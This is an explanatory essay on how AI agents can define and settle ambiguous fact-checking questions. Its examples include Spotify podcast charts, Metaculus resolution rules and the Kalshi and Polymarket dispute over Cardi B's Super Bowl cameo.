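# How AI agents should interpret ambiguous questions whose answers they must check themselves

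## What an agent must settle before it can check an answer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening pages and running code. In a verification task, the agent must establish whether something is or was true and find the evidence itself. A typical example is checking whether a podcast tops a chart. The request may not specify which chart, country or day, and until the agent settles those points, no evidence can count for or against an answer.

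One example of the problem is a question from Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, about whether The Joe Rogan Experience, an American interview podcast, would be first on the Spotify Podcast Charts on 31 March 2025. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full text. Below the title, the question's author had added the instruction "Ensure settings are on United States and Top Podcasts". Under the rule that follows, the answer is yes if the show is exactly first on the linked page "when checked by Metaculus on or after March 31, 2025", and no otherwise.

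The author needed that instruction because Spotify has no single podcast chart. In January 2025 its help page, *Podcast charts*, listed a Top Podcasts chart of 200 shows for each country, a Top Episodes chart of 200 episodes that were gaining popularity, and charts of 50 shows by category. Someone who opened Top Episodes, or the Top Podcasts chart for Germany, would find a number one and no sign that it was from the wrong list. The day matters too, because Spotify updates the charts daily. SPORTbible reported that Amy Poehler's new podcast took first place from Rogan's on 21 March, three days after launching and ten days before the date in the question.

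### The vocabulary of settling a question

The author used the settings to operationalize the question, which means replacing its loose wording with an exact procedure whose result counts as the answer. The procedure is to open a specific page, choose two specific settings, and look at the top line on a specific date. A question can have several reasonable meanings, called readings, and an operationalization fixes one reading and discards the rest.

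Forecasting sites have had to develop terms for how questions are settled, because their scores depend on it. Resolution is the final settling of a question as yes, no or annulled. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, since forecasters rely on the text when they commit to a forecast. If two careful people reasonably understand the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The resolution source is the page, dataset or publication named in the criteria as deciding the answer, which in the Rogan question is Spotify's chart page. The instruction about settings in that question is in the description, not the criteria, although on Metaculus the criteria alone normally decide the answer.

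A resolver is the person, agent or group of agents that settles the question. At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, except for some important ones that go to a named council. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents as resolvers, with another agent to break ties when they disagreed.

Annulment means declaring that a question cannot be settled as yes or no. Metaculus uses the word only when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Bosse and colleagues use it more broadly, which suits an agent better. An expert who reviewed 100 of their questions found three that called for annulment. In one case a US government shutdown had halted data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the figure.

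Someone who types a question into a chat window gives no criteria and usually names no source, so the agent has to set the rules for checking the answer as well as apply them.

### Ambiguity, missing information, vagueness and uncertainty

An agent can fail to know the answer to a chart question for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

An agent asked whether Joe Rogan's show was the top podcast in the United States in early 2025 could find evidence for either answer. The survey firm Edison Research ranked it first for the first quarter, based on interviews with 5,068 weekly podcast consumers (Net Influencer, 2025). The measurement company Podscribe ranked it second for March, behind the political podcast MeidasTouch, which had 121.1 million downloads and views (Sportskeeda, *More than Joe Rogan, Candace Owens and Ben Shapiro. Combined*, 2025). Both rankings could be correct,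 because "top" can refer to a show's standing among surveyed listeners or to its count of downloads and views. A question is ambiguous when its wording supports two or more readings, and here the readings give opposite answers.

Suppose a user asks whether the show is first on Spotify's Top Podcasts chart today. No word in that request has a double meaning, but Spotify has a separate chart for each country and the user has not said which one they mean. The request therefore lacks information the agent needs to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinction between double meaning and missing information. In its example, a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit "one of my sisters", which is clear but does not specify which sister.

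Research on chatbots tends to be less strict. In their survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) classify questions that lack a time or place as "contextual ambiguity". They also found that researchers disagree about how to classify individual examples. One team classified a query about the real name of Gwen Stacy, a Spider-Man character, as having missing elements, while another classified it as a gap between literal and implied meaning.

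Agents have a practical reason to distinguish ambiguous requests from incomplete ones, because a missing detail is easier to overlook than a word with two senses. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, compared instructions that were ambiguous about a goal, a piece of context or a constraint with instructions that omitted it. In all three cases, omission lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did. Whether a request is missing something also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a query as underspecified only if the query and the available context together fail to determine what the user wants done. For example, if a user has discussed American audiences throughout the conversation, the context supplies the country even if the query doesn't name it.

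A question may also be vague. Metaculus' *What will be the ranking of the All-In podcast* (2025), a sister question to the one about Rogan, resolved to a place between 31 and 40 on Spotify's chart. Even the exact rank would not settle whether All-In is popular on Spotify, because "popular" has no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates borderline cases that a better method of inquiry would settle from those that no method could, because the question itself is incomplete. It also notes that a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which sense they meant, but cannot find a cut-off for a vague word like "popular" by consulting their intentions, because the ordinary word has none. An agent may choose a cut-off, such as the top 50, but should tell the user what it is. The encyclopedia advises judging such choices by their simplicity, fit with existing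 usage and fruitfulness.

The remaining problem is uncertainty about the facts. An agent might be asked on 7 April 2025 which show led the US Top Podcasts chart on 31 March. It knows exactly what to look for but doesn't yet know the answer, because the live page now shows a later chart. Metaculus has a resolution called "Ambiguous" for cases of this kind, where reports conflict or the expected data have disappeared. The name is confusing because it refers to unclear facts, not unclear wording.

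More research reliably helps only with the last of these, and only if evidence survives, such as a saved copy of the chart. It can supply missing information that is within reach, in the earlier conversation or the user's account settings, but reading Spotify's website won't reveal which country the user had in mind. When a question is ambiguous, research can identify the possible readings and test whether they lead to the same answer, which would make the choice between them unimportant. If the answers differ, the choice still belongs to the user. When a question is vague, research can establish the rank on the chart but not where the vague term's boundary lies.

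Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and cannot. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division does not hold for agents that talk to people. Uncertainty about what an underspecified question means seems irreducible when a system can only compute, but becomes reducible once the system can ask the user. An agent working unattended cannot ask, so it must choose an interpretation itself.

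### Forecasting an event and establishing that it happened

The All-In question also shows how prediction differs from resolution. On 18 March 2025, 36 forecasters together gave a 36% chance to a rank between 16 and 30 and a 21.5% chance to the range that proved correct. One question isn't enough to call that forecast a mistake. Forecasts are judged by calibration, which means that events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, and measuring it takes many questions. A resolution can be judged on one question, and a resolver who had put All-In at rank 25 on 31 March would have been wrong.

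In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) discusses markets in which a contract pays a dollar if an event occurs and nothing if it does not, so an incorrect resolution pays the wrong people. Kota considers resolution closer to fact verification, the task of retrieving evidence for a claim and classifying the claim as true or false, than to forecasting.

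Forecasting and resolving a question need different evidence. Rogan's show had led Spotify's charts for years, which was an excellent reason to forecast that it would come first. That history is poor evidence that the show held first place on any particular day, as 21 March showed. An agent with a strong expectation but no record of the chart has only a forecast, and should not report it as a finding. Unclear wording is also a bigger problem for the resolver. A forecaster who does not know which chart will count can spread the probability over both, but a resolver must choose one or annul the question.

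### When the same agent sets the meaning and grades the result

On Metaculus, a user proposes a question, moderators edit it, forecasters can complain about its wording while it is open, and an administrator resolves it. In a verification task, one agent may do all of this, leaving nobody else to notice if it misreads the question.

A little arithmetic makes the point. Let p be the chance that the agent picks the reading the user intended, a the chance that it then answers correctly under that reading, and c the chance that an answer reached under a wrong reading happens to be right anyway. The overall chance of a right answer is

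p × a + (1 − p) × c.

Suppose p is 80%, a is 95% and c is 50%. The total is then 86%. If the agent rechecks the chart until it never misreads it, a rises to 100% and the total to 90%. The remaining ten points of error come entirely from misinterpreting the question, so rechecking the chart cannot remove them.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that operate a computer through typed commands tried to check 99.5% of their complete draft solutions. About 93% of the errors they reported were real, but many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly found. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some engineering simulation programs also passed the agents' own checks and then failed an independent evaluation. In these programming tasks, a hidden test eventually exposes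 the mistake. A question about a podcast chart usually has no such test, so these figures may well overstate how reliably agents check answers to questions of that kind.

One cause is that agents check their work with the same information they used to produce it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The top line of another country's chart is a plausible wrong value. Missing instructions can even make an agent appear more successful. In *AM-Bench*, agents completed half a percentage point more tasks when the constraint was missing than when they had full instructions, but every completed run without the constraint failed the constraint checks.

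An agent can be justifiably certain about what a chart shows when the user meant a different one, and a single confidence score will not expose this mistake. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents report two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for doubt about whether the user has fully specified the goal.

### The order of the work

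A verification task has five stages. The agent first defines the question by writing down what would count as yes, what would count as no, and which source is authoritative. If more than one definition is reasonable, it chooses one. It then reads the source, with the right country, chart and date selected. Next, it establishes the outcome from that source, or from other records if the page has changed or gone. Finally, it decides whether to report the answer alone, the answer with the definition it used, or that the matter cannot be established.

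These steps are worth doing in order, especially the first ones. An agent that looks at three charts before deciding which one counts can end up choosing the reading that gives the tidiest answer, and the user can't tell from the final reply that it chose the reading last. The agent sometimes has to return to an earlier step, for example when the chosen source turns out not to publish the figure. Doing so changes the question, and the agent should report that change to the user.

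## Turning a vague question into a checkable one

Forecasting platforms rely on people to write questions that somebody else can settle later. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues gave that job to AI agents and published the agents' instructions. An agent that has to define its own question can borrow much of their method. Unlike a user, though, they wanted a large set of questions for testing how well AI models forecast, and it did not matter much which questions they ended up with.

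### From a news article to a finished question

The process starts with a seed, any piece of text that gives the agent a subject. As seeds, the researchers used 2,000 news articles found through the databases GDELT and Media Cloud, and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without a seed, models tended to repeat themselves and pick topics too broad to settle.

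An agent with web search then read each seed and proposed up to seven loose questions, which have a clear direction but are not yet precise enough to settle objectively. Search was important because, in earlier trials without it, models invented resolution sources and wrote questions about events that could no longer happen, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had already postponed it to 2026.

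Next, another agent rewrote each loose question as a title, a background section and a set of resolution criteria. Its instructions require it to define every relevant term, such as what counts as a meeting in a question about whether Putin and Zelensky will meet before 2026. The period needs a start date as well as an end date, so that earlier events don't count by accident. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes a question with this problem, about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, so the question resolved as ambiguous.

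The strictest instructions concern the resolution source, which must exist and contain the answer on the day of settlement. A regularly scheduled statistical release is acceptable, but a consulting firm's one-off report on AI investment is not, because the firm may never publish it or may leave out the needed figure. The agent can leave the source unspecified only for events that major newspapers are certain to cover, such as the death of the Dalai Lama.

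This produced 14,073 refined questions, and separate agents then checked each one. Two rated its quality and its freedom from ambiguity as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only questions rated "great" on both passed. A third judged whether an AI agent could settle the question, and the required rating was "very certainly yes", meaning a better than 95% chance of success. A fourth made a quick forecast to catch questions with an almost certain answer, but there were so few of these that the researchers kept them. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions left, just under 11% of the total.

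An agent working for a user cannot filter like this, because it has one question and can't swap it for a better one. Instead, it can rewrite whatever fails the checks. It also needs to compare the refined question with the loose one behind it. None of the researchers' four checking agents did this, so a question that had changed the subject could still pass.

### The two checklists

The agent that checks for ambiguity works through five items. It answers true, false or "does not apply" for four of them: whether every key term is defined, whether the date includes a year and a time zone, whether thresholds are exact, and whether technicalities could produce an answer contrary to the spirit of the question. A threshold of "50%", for example, is not exact because it leaves open whether 50% itself is enough.

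The last item is a score from 0 to 100 for whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. A question about a published number scores high, unless the page has several numbers that could be the relevant one. A question about whether a newspaper "endorsed" somebody scores low, because readers have to interpret the article.

An agent could run this test almost literally by giving its definition to several fresh copies of itself and comparing their answers, although copies of one model may well share a misreading. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the company where Bosse and colleagues work, describes a test that takes less work. If the agents' written reasoning is mostly about what the question means, the criteria are too loose. The guide's example is "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean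 issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger in a driverless car, which could happen months apart.

For the resolvability checklist, the checking agent considers whether a later agent could easily find the source and whether the source is 99% likely to exist then. If the criteria name a page, the checking agent has to open it, because the later agent will have the same tools and a page that doesn't load today probably won't load then. It confirms that the page is free to read and has the section or column the question depends on. It also considers whether the publisher has recently changed how it calculates the figure, then reports the value currently on the page. A person should also be able to settle the question within ten minutes.

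These checks missed some bad questions, including the two whose permitted sources did not publish the required figure. Opening the page and looking for the column should have revealed this.

The instruction to look up the current value also causes a problem when the question is about today, because the agent sees the answer and may then adjust the definition to fit. When the question is about a future date, today's value is only background. The agent can avoid this problem by writing the definition first or by testing the page on a similar case. For example, if the question is about the top podcast in the United States, the agent can open the German chart to confirm that the site publishes numbered ranks without seeing the US leader.

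### The Spotify question as a full specification

Bosse and colleagues use the question about Joe Rogan's podcast only as an example in their instructions for spotting duplicates, so their checking agents never rated it. It would probably have failed because it doesn't give a time zone and its criteria don't specify which Spotify chart to use.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, has a template for questions of this type called *STREAMRANK*. It has blanks for the item, platform, chart, rank and date, followed by rules for ties, alternative versions, later revisions and missing data. The table below fills in similar blanks for the Rogan question.

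| Slot | In the original question | In a full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Joe Rogan Experience | The same |
| Source | Spotify's podcast charts website | The same |
| Measure | Empty | Place on the chart, by whatever formula Spotify uses that day |
| Rank | "Exactly 1st" | The same |
| Country | United States, in the description only | United States |
| Chart type | Top Podcasts, in the description only | Top Podcasts, all categories |
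| Moment | 31 March 2025 in the title, "on or after" it in the criteria | The chart on display at noon on 31 March 2025 |
| Time zone | Empty | UTC |
| Ties | Empty | A shared first place counts as first |
| Corrections | Empty | Changes after that moment do not count |
| Fallback source | Empty | The saved copy from that day closest to noon, then a dated report naming the country and chart |
| No evidence | Empty | Neither yes nor no: the matter cannot be established |

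Leaving the measure unspecified does no harm if the agent reports only a rank, but it becomes a problem if the agent also says that the show had the biggest audience. Spotify bases Top Podcasts on "weekly unique audience", according to its current help page. Cridland's *How do the podcast charts work?* quotes a different description from the company, that the chart reflects each day's unique streams. A show with one very popular episode a week could lead by one of these measures and not by the other.

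The date is the worst gap, because the criteria allow a check on any later day. An administrator who looked on 3 April could follow the criteria exactly and still settle the question with the wrong chart. Metaculus applies UTC when a question names no time zone, and 31 March in UTC began at 8 pm on 30 March in New York. The noon in the table comes from another Metaculus convention, for questions whose answer is a date with no time of day.

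Newer question-writing systems handle time more carefully. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) has its agent record three separate times: the deadline for forecasts, the last moment at which observations count, and the date by which someone must settle the question. The agent writes Beijing time in the question text and UTC in the data fields. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast events as a replayed news archive unfolds, also had to make resolution dates more reliable when it adapted an earlier question-writing method. A verification task involves no forecasting, so it doesn't need a forecast deadline, but the other two times still differ when an agent checks a past chart.

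Spotify's US daily song chart for 29 June 2026 is an example of the corrections problem. *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026) describes how Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" gained 70% more streams in a day and took first place. Kalshi paid out on that result. The next day Spotify removed 523,000 of the song's streams, which would have put it fourth, but did not change the published chart. Davies had warned Kalshi before the payout and lost $4,500 on it, so this is one side's account of Kalshi's conduct. Spotify did confirm that the streams were not from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026). If a user asks whether "Earrings" was the top song that day, the answer depends on whether they mean the published chart, where it was first, or genuine listening, where it was not.

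An agent should not copy Kalshi's rule for missing data, under which contracts on a named song or show resolve to no if no chart is available by the final date. An exchange needs a rule like this because it has to pay somebody, but an agent that followed it would tell the user that Rogan's show was not first when nobody knows. Metaculus' default is more helpful. It replaces an unavailable source with a functional equivalent, though the agent then has to judge what is equivalent. A saved copy of Spotify's page would qualify, but a survey of podcast listeners would not, because it measures something else.

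Few requests need all twelve lines. The full list mainly helps the agent notice which slots could change the answer. If Rogan's show led the chart every day that week, the choice of hour and time zone makes no difference, and the agent can leave both out of its reply.

### Proxies and what they cost

Some words are hard to define even with care. For these, Bosse and colleagues suggest a proxy, a specific indicator that stands in for something larger. In their example, the question of whether China and Taiwan will go to war before 2027 becomes whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war".

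The two questions can have different answers. A naval blockade followed by a landing might be a war without the missiles, and a single exchange of twelve missiles that ended the same evening might not count as one. The original question in the example also runs to 2027, but its replacement stops at 2025. This is probably a typing error, and it shows how easily a rewrite can change a question by accident.

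In *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Rethink Priorities, 2021), Gil calls a question misaligned when its wording is clear but doesn't cover what the asker cares about. In one of Gil's cases, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment on the details, so the contract resolved to no. The rule had seemed reasonable because the department's statements usually reflect whether a launch has happened.

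Chart positions are proxies too, if the user wants to know whether a podcast is popular. Apple's main podcast chart largely reflects how many new followers a show has gained in recent days. Cridland illustrates this with two imaginary shows. One gains three subscribers a day for three years, reaches about 3,000 and never appears on the chart. The other gains 200 in one day, reaches 230 and appears at number 20.

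Whether a proxy is worth using depends on how often it would give a different answer from the original question. Let d be the chance that the two answers differ, and let a be the chance that the agent settles the proxy correctly. For a yes-or-no question, and assuming the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of a right answer to the original question is

(1 − d) × a + d × (1 − a).

The second term covers cases where the proxy is misleading but the agent misjudges it, and so ends up right by luck. Suppose the agent could judge the vague question directly and be right 80% of the time, and could settle the proxy correctly 95% of the time. If the answers to the two questions differ in one case out of ten, using the proxy is better, at 86%. If they differ in one case out of five, it is worse, at 77%. The break-even point is about one in six. An agent will rarely know d precisely, but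 it can try to describe a realistic situation in which the answer to the proxy is yes and the answer to the original question is no, and another in which the answers are reversed. If it can easily describe both, the proxy is a poor one.

A good proxy can also get worse over time. The organisation that publishes it may change its methods, as Gil points out, and people may start to manipulate it once money depends on it. The fake streams for "Earrings" look like an example of such manipulation. The betting would have made the chart less useful to someone who only wanted to know which song Americans were playing most.

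One remedy is to use several proxies and treat each as evidence about the original question, not as a replacement for it. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find informative questions, has a model generate indicators for questions that are too broad or too distant to answer directly. For nuclear safety in 2050, these might include the number of nuclear power plants, weapons and accidents. Similarly, an agent can give a podcast's Spotify rank and its place in a listener survey, then say how well the two support calling it popular.

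### When an agent may change the question

The refining instructions tell the agent that faithfulness to the original question is desirable but that quality comes first. They ask it to be willing to change a numerical threshold to make the outcome more uncertain, ideally so that a reasonable forecaster would put the probability between 30% and 70%. This makes sense for a test set, because the loose questions came from another agent and nobody needed the answers.

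When a user is waiting for an answer, the agent should check the question they asked. If someone asks whether a podcast is in the top ten, perhaps because an advertising contract depends on it, an agent that checks the top five has answered a different question. FutureSearch's guide likewise tells users to pass a prediction market's criteria to the agent word for word, and says that paraphrasing them is the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a market "for the wrong reason".

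"Quality" in these instructions includes both clarity, such as definitions, time zones and a source that exists, and interest, such as an uncertain outcome and room for experts to disagree. An agent checking a fact for a user needs a clear question but should ignore whether it is interesting. It should not alter the user's question just because the answer is obvious to anyone who opens the right page.

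Some clarifying changes need more permission from the user than others. An agent can fill in a missing detail, such as the time zone, without asking, as long as it states its choice whenever that could affect the answer. Replacing a word with a proxy is a bigger change. It is acceptable when no direct test is available and the agent words its reply in terms of the proxy, so that the user reads "number 34 on Spotify's US chart" and not "popular". The agent can change a threshold, date or place that the user specified only if the user agrees, unless the user has asked for help writing a question and so wants the agent's suggestions.

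### How good the written questions were

Bosse and colleagues hired expert forecasters to rate 149 of the generated questions. The paper reports that the experts accepted 122, rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 122 is almost certainly a misprint for 112, because the reported figures add up to 159 and the paper gives the accepted share as 75.2%, which matches 112 out of 149. A user has no reason to mind a trivial question, so for a user's purposes 137 of the 149 (92%) were sound. The experts found serious faults in the other 8%, even though the pipeline was meant to let through only questions with the top rating for clarity.

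A second measure uses a random sample of 100 questions that one expert reviewed, three of which were annulled. To estimate the annulment rate for the whole set, the researchers initially assumed that every rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely, then updated on the sample. This gives (3 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, which lies inside the interval. The sample still suggests that the agents' rate may be lower, because if their true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer annulments only about 4% of the time. The paper's abstract states that the system exceeds Metaculus in producing verifiable, unambiguous questions, but its conclusion section calls the two annulment rates comparable, which is the safer reading.

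The comparison is also uneven because the agents' questions all had to resolve within about three months of being written, while Metaculus asks about events on many timescales. A longer period leaves more time for a source to close or an assumption to fail. The 8% also covers more than bad wording. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the company's own summary of the study, attributes it to "ambiguity or other issues", and until April 2023 Metaculus used a single label for unclear questions and unclear facts. Likewise, the government shutdown, not bad wording, caused one of the agents' three annulments.

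Annulment rates probably understate how many questions are ambiguous, whoever writes them. A gap in the criteria causes trouble only if something happens that the criteria don't clearly cover. If Rogan's show had stayed at number one throughout the first half of April 2025, the words "on or after" would have made no difference, and the question would have counted as clear.

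## Choosing between the wording and the purpose of a question

Even an author who specifies a question carefully can fail to anticipate an event that later occurs. The resolver must then decide how the criteria apply. Its main options are to follow the literal words, follow what the asker evidently wanted to know, follow custom (the ordinary use of a word or the way resolvers have settled similar questions), or annul the question.

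The wording of even a simple household rule can conflict with its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) gives the example of a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording without dirtying the floor, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet obeys the wording but dirties the floor. Textualism is the legal term for following the wording in such cases, and purposivism is the term for following the purpose.

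### The Cardi B dispute

On 8 February 2026, the American rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced alongside other singers and actors. Cohen (2026), in the Associated Press report *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*, wrote that it was unclear whether she was singing along. According to the law firm Steptoe, she had no microphone, but Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) described her as "dancing and singing".

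Traders had bet on whether Cardi B would perform, both on Kalshi and on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market. Kalshi's market on who would perform drew more than $47.3 million and Polymarket's drew about $10 million, but these totals include bets on every artist listed. More than $5 million of the Polymarket money was on Cardi B, according to Front Office Sports, and Kalshi declined to give a figure for her. Steptoe's figure of about $57 million bet on Cardi B alone is too high because it combines the two markets' totals for all artists.

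The newsletter article *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces both sets of rules. Kalshi required the artist to appear on stage or in the official broadcast, to perform "(including dancing, singing, DJ-ing, e.g.)", and to be either a scheduled performer or a guest in another artist's performance. Kalshi also listed things that did not count as a performance, including "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments".

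Kalshi paused trading and declared no winner. It invoked a rule that let it settle at the last traded price, which was 26 cents for a Yes contract and 74 cents for a No. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reported that one trader with Yes contracts complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, after receiving $1,300 instead of the $5,000 that a Yes would have paid. The payments depended on the last traded price, not on what each trader had paid, although some coverage called them refunds. Someone who bought Yes at 60 cents lost 34 cents on each contract.

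Polymarket's criteria required only that Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the show. The main source was to be footage of the show, supplemented by credible reporting. At some point Polymarket added a note that taking part without singing was enough, and some traders complained that this came only after the show. The market first resolved to yes, but traders disputed the result. That sent the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, and the final answer was also yes. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) confirmed in March that Polymarket had counted the appearance as a performance and that Kalshi had "punted".

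The two exchanges had different rules, which partly explains the split. But two careful resolvers could also reach different answers from Kalshi's text alone. One trader argued for yes by distinguishing "performs", which Kalshi defined to include dancing, from "a performance", the term used in its exclusions. The three conditions used "performance" only for the other artist's show, so on this reading the exclusions applied only to that show, which was Bad Bunny's and clearly a performance. A resolver could reply that the exclusion specifically covers dancing without singing, so it should limit the general mention of dancing above it.

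A resolver could also follow the legal "irreconcilability canon", under which neither of two truly contradictory provisions takes effect. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) lists this canon among the devices courts use on badly drafted laws. Striking out both of Kalshi's lines on dancing would leave "performs" undefined, much as on Polymarket.

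Kalshi also gave two different accounts of the problem. In its notice to traders, it blamed ambiguity over whether the appearance was a qualifying performance. A spokesperson then told CBS News that "The rules were clear" and that the doubt was about whether she was singing. An agent should work out whether the rules or the facts are unclear, because a recording from close to the stage might settle whether she sang but could not reconcile two contradictory rules.

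### The case for each option

The best argument for following the literal words is that everyone could read them in advance. They also leave the resolver little room for its own preferences, and another person can check the result. But this approach gives no answer when the words contradict each other, as Kalshi's did, and in other cases its answer misleads anyone who hasn't read the rules. In June 2026 Polymarket settled a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed "no". According to Mwenda (2026), the company had sold bitcoin before the deadline, but the filing that revealed the sale came too late. "No" may have been the right way to settle the contracts, but it is the wrong answer for someone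 who wants to know whether Strategy sold.

Purpose can guide a resolver in situations that nobody foresaw. People word a question to find something out, and that aim often still makes sense when the wording no longer fits the facts. But the aim can be hard to know. Some Cardi B traders presumably cared whether she would sing and others whether she would turn up, so their market had no single purpose. The organisation that writes the question may also have aims that the people answering it do not share. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), a proposed class action, challenges Kalshi's use of a "death carveout" to settle a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader by a certain date. Most people would say that a leader who dies is out of office, but an exchange may not want its customers to profit from a death.

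Following custom gives a word the meaning most readers already expect and treats similar cases alike, which is also why courts follow earlier rulings. But custom doesn't settle a question when two customs conflict. A different Kalshi contract, *VENUEPERFORMANCE*, covers artists appearing at a venue and states that for guest appearances "Playing an instrument and/or dancing also counts". A resolver who used it as a guide on Cardi B would lean towards yes. A later version of the contract used for the Super Bowl, Kalshi's *PERFORM*, no longer mentions dancing and requires a perceptible musical contribution, such as audible singing, which points to no.

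People can disagree just as much about what an ordinary word means. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question, with over $200 million in trading, about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that there was no tie. The voters decided the answer was no.

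Annulment avoids inventing a fact, and it is the right choice when neither the wording nor the purpose favours an answer, but a resolver should not use it to avoid a question that is hard but answerable. Kalshi's settlement was not quite an annulment, since it paid the two sides different amounts. Those amounts are not evidence about what happened in the show. The last price of 26 cents reflected traders' guesses about what Kalshi would decide, so an agent should not report it as a 26% chance that Cardi B performed. An agent that answers in sentences can also give the user more information than "annulled" does, by saying that she danced and mouthed the words and that it found no clear evidence that she sang.

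### Manheim's case for principles

David Manheim, who has written about resolving forecasting questions, argues that principles should sometimes take priority over detailed rules. He thinks forecasting sites have handled conflicts between the two reasonably well, but without a clear framework. Writing more rules in advance does not always help, especially for long-range questions, because a rule can remove an ambiguity but make the question worse. For example, an author might specify that if a statistical agency changes its method, the last figure under the old method decides the answer. This rule always produces an answer, but it may be an answer nobody cares about any more.

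Manheim's main example is a question about whether Democrats would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the US Senate. The wording is clear, but if Congress passed the same measures in another bill, the answer would be no even though the policy had become law. Manheim prefers to ask whether Congress will enact a bill "such as" H.R. 2280 that limits straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. The new wording has grey areas, but it is closer to what people want to know.

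One objection to principles is that they make outcomes less predictable. In the comments on the argument, Manheim agreed with a critic that there was no decisive case for principles over rules, and that the harm from ambiguity could outweigh the gain in fidelity. Manheim also argued, more narrowly, that intent should decide between readings when the wording seems ambiguous but should not change the result when the wording is clear. The critic replied that readers can disagree about whether wording is clear, and still doubted that an adaptable approach could work for more than a small group of like-minded forecasters. Manheim answered with the example of the gun bill, but accepted that the looser question would be worse under the existing system and that the boundaries were tricky.

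Manheim's two claims are sensible, and they leave less to principles than the original argument did. Under the second claim, a resolver would have to answer no to the H.R. 2280 question even if the same policy passed in another bill, so it is up to whoever writes the question to prevent this. The critic's point about clarity still holds, because a resolver must decide whether the wording is clear before it knows which claim applies. People with a stake in the answer also tend to find their own reading clear. The trader who argued for yes on the Cardi B question called that answer "undeniable" and "unambiguous", while Kalshi's spokesperson thought the rules clearly excluded background dancing.

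### Strangers' bets and one person's question

In a prediction market, strangers bet money against each other on the same written question. If the resolver departs from the wording to honour what one trader meant, another trader loses money. Steptoe therefore advises exchanges to define key terms, name the deciding sources and test the wording on awkward cases before trading opens, and to limit their own discretion afterwards. Telling a resolver to be "extremely literal", as Bosse and colleagues did, makes sense in this setting.

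A personal request has no opposing side that relied on its wording, so the agent should answer according to the user's purpose and treat the wording as evidence of that purpose. Suppose three users ask, in the same words, whether Cardi B performed at the 2026 Super Bowl. The first is listing everyone who took part in the show, so the answer is yes, as a guest who danced. The second is writing an article about who sang live, so the agent should say that it found no clear evidence that she did. The third held a Kalshi contract and probably wants to know that Kalshi declared no winner and paid 26 cents for a Yes.

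An agent that reads a question too literally can fail the user without getting a fact wrong. Someone who asks whether Joe Rogan's podcast was "still number one on Spotify in March 2025" may want to know whether it was still the leading show overall. An agent could answer no because Amy Poehler's podcast led the chart on 21 March. That one day might matter if a contract required first place throughout the month, but for this user it is a detail to mention after the main answer.

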